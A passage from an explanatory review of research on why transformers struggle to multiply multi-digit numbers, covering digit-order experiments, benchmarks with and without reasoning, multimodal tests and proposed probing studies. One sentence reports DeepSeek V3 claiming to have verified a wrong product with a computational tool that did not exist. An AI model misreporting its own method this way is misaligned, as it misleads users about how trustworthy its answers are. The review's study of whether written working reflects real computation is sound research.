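Interventions are better evidence, but Zhao and colleagues ran them only on addition. They trained networks to add four numbers of up to three digits, with the answer written units first. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the network never learned the other three digits, and its error rate on them stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing. Random labels can disrupt training in other ways, so they also kept the correct answers and left the thousands digit out of the loss. The error rate on the lower digits again stayed near 90% for 800,000 steps. Randomising the units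 digit, however, did not harm learning of the higher digits.

The network needed the thousands digit first, even though the thousands digit of such a sum depends on all twelve digits of the problem and the units digit on only four. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which digits with fewer dependencies come first.

Zhao and colleagues also used addition for their tests with larger networks, a pretrained model (Pythia-1B), written steps, other position encodings and other random seeds. For multiplication, they varied only the order of the answer digits and the length of the factor, and measured the mutual information. None of their multiplications had two long factors, so they didn't test the columns where several partial products are added.

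For the middle columns, the correlation and dependency explanations largely agree. A middle digit that depends on many partial products is only weakly correlated with any one digit of the factors, so the network has little to start from when learning it. The explanations differ mainly over the top digits, which correlation explains better.

Neither explanation of why networks learn the outer digits first also explains why some never learn the middle ones. Bai and colleagues' network learned the outer digits first both with and without the column-total target, but it went on to learn the middle digits only with the target. The order indicates only which digits are hard for these networks.

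### Experiments that would separate the causes

Repeating the Sorbonne researchers' comparison of formats with ordinary random problems instead of the balanced data would test whether the spaces alone are enough. If the spaced network still reached about 89%, the easy problems would be unnecessary. If it fell to about 1%, the network would need both the spaces and the easy problems.

The existing comparison also needs more than one compact run. If the format made no difference and one run in four failed by chance, there would be a 25% chance that the failed run was the compact one. The Sorbonne researchers propose running several seeds per format at equal compute. The compact run took twice as many steps on examples about half as long, so compute may already be nearly equal, and the extra seeds matter most.

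If the model needs a separate position to compute each answer digit, putting spaces between the digits of the answer alone should be enough, and spacing only the factors should help little. A useful control would put the same number of filler tokens in one block before the answer. The network would have the extra positions to compute in, but it would still have to predict most answer digits from the preceding digit's position.

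Training on other targets could separate the kinds of help that the column total combines. One such target is the sum of all factor digits up to the current column. For column 3 of 8331 × 5015, that is 8 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 5 + 0 + 1 + 5 = 26, whereas the column total is 49. The network would have to attend to the same distant digits, but it would not have to predict a value that includes products or carries. If this target worked, it would favour Bai and colleagues' view that the failing network never learns to attend to digits far enough away. Training on a target unrelated to the column total, such as the number of odd digits in the problem, could show whether any extra task helps.

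Deng and colleagues suggest hiding some of the factor digits during training and revealing them gradually. They expect the outer digits to reach high accuracy early, and each middle digit to improve only once the digits it needs are visible. They also predict that training on more problems with carries in the middle would speed up learning of the middle digits. The remedies in the table give some reason to doubt this, because random problems already contain many such carries and the extra training problems that helped were mostly easy.

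Zhao and colleagues' loss experiment could be repeated on products of two four-digit numbers. If the upper digits of a product depend on one another as they do in a sum, leaving column 7 out of the loss should prevent the network from learning columns 6 and 5 but should not affect columns 0 to 2.

Patching the digit pairs that the ICoT network appears to store would show whether it uses them. The same test would be just as useful on the answer-only network, which eventually learned column 2 and must therefore combine at least three partial products there. If that network stores pairs in the same way, it already has a method and has trouble extending it to column 3. If it doesn't, it may have learned column 2 by a method that can't extend to the middle of the product.

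## Whether small trained models explain large pretrained ones

The multiplication networks that researchers understand best are small and learned little besides arithmetic, but people often extend conclusions about them to large models. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* describes Bai and colleagues' two-layer network and adds that the long-range dependency problem appears throughout language modelling. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* bases its explanation on networks of two to twelve layers, all of which got less than 1% of four-digit products right. How well these explanations apply to large models depends partly on whether those models still fail in the same way.

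### Direct answers, reasoning and calculators

A large model's answers are comparable with those of the small networks only when it answers directly, without first reasoning or passing the numbers to a calculator or a program. Some models reason in text that users don't see, so a short reply isn't necessarily a direct answer.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 probably didn't get their perfect scores in *LLM Mental Math* by answering directly. The published method doesn't mention switching off hidden reasoning, and the 2025 edition, *are llms any good at mental math*, included reasoning models and answers with long written working. The test also has only 35 trials, five attempts at each of seven fixed problems, including 12 × 12, 1,234 × 5,678 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. People often use such digit sequences as examples, so some of the products may be in the training data.

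The improvement since 2025 is also uncertain. No model was marked correct on the nine-digit problem that year, but the test's software had rounded the expected answer, so it may have marked exact products as wrong. The 2026 update corrected the expected answer without rerunning the older models.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* measures direct answers better. The researchers disabled reasoning and started each reply with "Answer:", so the model had to give the number immediately. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, got 90.6% of four-digit products right. GPT-4 got 6% right at this length, and Bai and colleagues' answer-only network got about 1%. Qwen must therefore get most middle digits right, so errors in the middle digits of four-digit problems are no longer typical of every large model.

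Small pretrained models do much worse. Bolton and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, barely more than the longest products need. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit products right and Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 2.6%. The larger model didn't always do better, as the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 solved 60.8% of the whole problem set and the 2-billion-parameter version solved 56.4%.

The same model's accuracy varies greatly with its reasoning setting. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared several models at different reasoning settings, counting a product as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

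| Model | Low setting | Accuracy at low setting | Accuracy at maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | none | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 13.6% | 27.8% |

GPT-5 was by far the best of the five with maximal reasoning and nearly the worst without it, so its advantage evidently came from the steps it worked through before answering. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly concludes that, for tasks in general, most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from written-out reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a single pass through the network.

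Reasoning lets models multiply longer numbers, but only up to a point. Yuntian Deng, who led the work on implicit chain of thought, told AIhub that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled beyond nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled at four. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models scored above 50% up to eight-digit multiplication, smaller models' scores collapsed at four digits, and all of the models failed at fifteen. The frontier models' eight-digit scores suggest that they worked through intermediate steps.

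When a program does the calculation, the model only has to pass on the numbers correctly. The clearest measurement is for addition. Bie and colleagues tested numbers of up to 100 digits, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution kept its accuracy as the numbers grew.

A model's own account of its method doesn't reliably show which condition applies. In the 2025 edition of the informal test, DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had checked 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist. Its answer was 10,989,343,694,778, while the correct product is 10,989,169,755,678. The first five and last two digits are right, but the seven in between are all wrong. *Characterizing arithmetic length generalization performance in large language models* reports the same pattern more generally, with higher accuracy for the first and last few digits than for the middle ones.

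### Accuracy with text, images and speech

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplications as numerals, number words, images and, where possible, audio. They measured difficulty by the arithmetic load:

C = (total digits in both factors) × (non-zero digits in both factors)

For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16. When both factors have n digits and none are zero, C = 4n², which is four times the number of partial products. For each model and input type, the researchers fitted a curve that uses C to predict the chance of an exact product. The table shows the value of C at which the curve for numerals crosses 50%, and what that value implies for factors without zeros.

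| Model | C at 50% accuracy | 3×3 digits (C = 36) | 4×4 digits (C = 64) | 5×5 digits (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 86% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 99% | 68% | about 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

These are estimates from fitted curves, and the fit is loosest for Qwen3-VL-235B. The paper doesn't specify whether the models could write out steps, though the collapse in accuracy at five digits looks like what happens when models answer directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worked differently. It made no mistakes up to C = 100, and its accuracy began to fall only around C = 360, with ten-digit factors, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

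Accuracy falls far too steeply for occasional slips to explain. GPT-5.4 is 99% accurate with nine partial products but only 68% accurate with sixteen. If its errors in the partial products were independent, its accuracy with sixteen would be about 98%. Newer models can multiply longer numbers than GPT-4 could, but their accuracy still drops sharply beyond a certain length.

Balter and colleagues acknowledge that the load C is a crude measure. Multiplying a one-digit number by a five-digit number has the same C as multiplying two three-digit numbers, but it takes five partial products instead of nine. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 did much better on the one-by-five-digit problems.

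The input type often made little difference. GPT-4o's 50% point was between 51.6 and 53.0 for numerals and number words, whether given as text or images, and its audio version reached 53.1. The models read the numbers correctly in more than 99% of checks. Some models did worse mainly on number words in images, which lowered Grok 4.20's 50% point from 69.9 to 50.8. For the models with stable results, the limit seems to lie in the calculation rather than in reading the problem.

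### Which written procedure a model favours

Balter and colleagues also tested whether models lean towards a particular way of multiplying. They compared three:

- splitting a factor: 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36
- column multiplication: digit by digit from the units, with carries
- rounding and correcting: 49 × 51 = 50² − 1

They added short openings for each procedure, such as "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts", to the same problems and measured the model's average loss per token on each opening. A lower loss means the model assigns the opening a higher probability. The table gives the difference in loss from a neutral opening about solving the problem step by step.

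| Procedure | 30B, text | 30B, image | 235B, text | 235B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a factor | −0.51 | +0.92 | +1.47 | +1.46 |
| Rounding and correcting | −0.44 | +1.65 | +1.88 | +2.21 |
| Column multiplication | −0.44 | +0.98 | +2.34 | +2.27 |

Splitting a factor scored best for both Qwen3-VL models, but this is weak evidence of a real preference. The losses in text were about 6.4 to 7.3 per token, so each token of these openings had an average probability of roughly 0.1% to 0.2%. The test therefore ranks sentences that the models would almost never write. For the 235B model, all three openings were less likely than the neutral one. The best-scoring procedure also matched the one a problem was designed for only about a third of the time, which is the rate expected from picking one of the three at random.

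Balter and colleagues also trained small sets of additional weights on about 1,000 worked examples of each procedure. Over 432 comparisons per model, the added weights corrected one wrong answer and spoiled 113 right ones in the 30B model, and corrected four and spoiled 117 in the 235B model. They conclude that the original models do better by choosing between procedures than they would by using any single one. However, weights trained only on the format of worked solutions also spoiled far more answers than they corrected, so the damage may come from disturbing the model in general.

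Even a strong preference for a written procedure would be little evidence of how a model calculates a direct answer, because the model may write out one method and calculate by another.

### Changing a row that the model has written

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the long multiplication they write. The researchers told models to multiply two-digit numbers by writing both rows, adding them and stating the answer. For 62 × 79, the rows are 558 and 4340, which add to 4898. The researchers then raised or lowered one row by 1 to 9 and let the model continue. If 558 becomes 561, a model that adds its rows should write 4901, while one that gets the sum some other way may still write 4898.

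They altered each row in turn and counted the model as using its rows if either change shifted the sum by exactly the right amount.

| Model | Sum followed an altered row | Unaltered rows added up to the final answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 20.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.4% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.6% | 82.3% | 80.5% |

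(The method section says that the first column for the three smaller models comes from a linear probe trained on the outcomes of this test. The appendix treats the Qwen3-8B figure as a direct result of the test.)

Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B but used the rows in its working less often. On 40.3% of problems, its working was consistent, but its sum didn't follow a row that had been altered. Hong and colleagues call this direct recall, but the model could also be recalculating the product from the two factors. Either would be easier for a model that is good at answering directly, and two-digit products are short enough to answer that way. Hong and colleagues caution against inferring a trend from one larger model.

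The scoring can underestimate how often a model uses its rows, because a model that adds the altered rows incorrectly counts as not using them. It can also overestimate this, because success with either row counts as using both. There is a separate reason to doubt that Llama relies on its rows. Its final answer was correct more often than its rows added up to that answer, so on at least 14.6% of problems it gave the right product with rows that didn't add up to it, unless the scoring misread some rows.

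Using the rows seems to improve accuracy. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own solutions, keeping those where the written working agreed with the probe's output, whether or not the answer was right. Gemma's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 81.4%. Repeating the altered-row test on longer factors would be informative, because a model that can't find a four- or five-digit product directly should depend much more on its rows.

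### Similar codes for digits

The small-network findings may apply to large models because both kinds of model are transformers. Both have to combine digits through attention, and both have a fixed number of layers for each token. They also represent numbers in similar ways. Bolton and colleagues review earlier studies that found wave-like number codes in several pretrained models, including GPT-J and Phi-2, and Bai and colleagues used the same kind of code to describe the digits in their small network.

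Qwen3.5-2B's errors fit such a code, since most of its wrong tens digits had the correct parity. On the pentagonal prism in Bai and colleagues' network, an error of this kind would correspond to the right pentagonal face but the wrong corner.

This doesn't show that the pretrained model calculates a column total. In 34 × 27 = 918, the column total for the tens is 21 + 8 + 2 = 31, which is odd, so the tens digit is odd. But a model could also get this from the product's last digit, 8, and its remainder on division by 4, which is 2. Every number with both properties has an odd tens digit, so heuristic neurons for remainders could produce this pattern without any carry.

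The Llama and Gemma models didn't show the pattern, though Bolton and colleagues suspect that low accuracy may hide it.

Implicit chain of thought also worked on GPT-2, which was already pretrained on general text, so pretraining doesn't prevent a transformer from learning exact multiplication. But GPT-2 was then trained on a large number of multiplications, and the result doesn't show how a pretrained model multiplies without that extra training.

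### Tokens, digit order, depth and data

In Bai and colleagues' account, each answer digit has its own prediction step, which doesn't fit models whose tokens hold several digits. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left turns 8331 × 5015 into "833", "1", "×", "501" and "5", and the answer into "417", "799" and "65". To produce "799", the model has to determine the digits in columns 4, 3 and 2 in a single step, so column 3 has no separate step in which to look for its total.

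Grouping several digits into one token is an obstacle for models such as Llama 3, but not for Qwen and Gemma, which use a token for each digit. Spacing out the digits so that Llama also received them one at a time didn't give it Qwen's error pattern. Balter and colleagues' results also suggest that the grouping of input digits isn't the main limit for GPT-4o, since number words and audio contain no such groups. The model still has to produce its answer in tokens, though, and models that can write steps may first copy the problem into numerals.

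The networks also write the digits in a different order. Bai and colleagues' network writes the units digit first, whereas a large model normally writes the leading digit first, before it has any lower digits of the answer to work from. The spaced network in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* is closer to a large model in this respect.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models can do this when adding. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, while it added three ten-digit numbers, writing the leading digit first. From the internal state at a middle digit, they could read the column sum, the carry-in, the correct digit and the digit the model was about to write, even when the last two differed. They also used the decoded quantities to correct some of the model's mistakes. Multiplication is a harder case, because the carry-in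 can be larger than the 0, 1 or 2 possible here and the column sums require multiplying digits.

Depth is a more serious difference. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so it could in principle use successive layers to pass a carry from one column to the next. A two-layer network has too few layers for this and has to combine the lower columns nearly all at once. Small networks may therefore need the attention tree only because they have so few layers, though a deeper network won't necessarily learn a better method.

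Training data differs just as much. Bai and colleagues' answer-only network was trained only on four-digit problems, whereas pretraining text can include short products, multiplication tables and worked solutions. The small-network experiments suggest that such a mixture helps. The local optimum that trapped the answer-only network may therefore have little bearing on pretrained models. Qwen3.5-397B's score of 90.6% shows that a large model can get past the four-digit barrier, but it doesn't show whether general text or deliberate training in arithmetic made this possible.

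Results about extra positions also change in large models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* inserted meaningless filler tokens before Qwen3-235B's direct answers to four-digit multiplications. Some fillers raised accuracy and others lowered it, and the effect depended on the number of examples in the prompt. Without examples, the improvement persisted even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to the problem. The model couldn't have been calculating partial products at those positions, so filler can help a pretrained model without storing carries. This weakens any direct inference from the spaced network to large models.

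So far, research on small networks has identified multiplication methods and causes of error that large models might share. It hasn't established which method a large model uses, and the small networks fail most clearly on numbers of a length that at least one large model now handles well.

### A test inside a large model

The missing experiment is to look for column totals in a large pretrained model answering directly. Qwen3.5-397B would be a good subject because its weights are open and it solves most four-digit problems. If its accuracy falls sharply on longer factors, comparing four-digit problems with longer ones would resemble Bai and colleagues' comparison of a successful and a failing network, but within a single model.

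For each middle column, researchers could train a linear probe to predict the column total from every layer. They would probe the position where the model predicts that column's digit, and also earlier positions, because the model writes the leading digit first. The probe would have to clearly outperform a weighted sum of the factor digits, which can approximate a column total. It should also work on problems whose products have the same leading and final digits but different middle ones, so that it can't succeed with only an estimate of the product.

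If the column total is readable, activation patching can test whether the model uses it. One suitable pair is 8331 × 5015 and 8341 × 5015, where column 3 differs only in its carry-in. The test would also need pairs with different column sums, to distinguish a carry from a finished digit.

If a model instead combines estimates and remainders, its middle digits should depend on neurons that represent the size, endings or remainders of the whole product. Changing the state that supposedly holds one carry shouldn't shift one digit by a predictable amount. Bolton and colleagues propose a related test on Qwen, using probes and patching to see whether layers that lose the exact digit still encode whether it is odd or even.

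Any failures on longer factors would be just as informative. If the model has the correct column totals but writes wrong digits, it has gathered the partial products and fails at a later step. If it has accurate column sums but wrong carry-ins, it fails at carrying. If it lacks even the column sums for the middle columns, its failure would resemble that of Bai and colleagues' answer-only network, despite differences in size and training.
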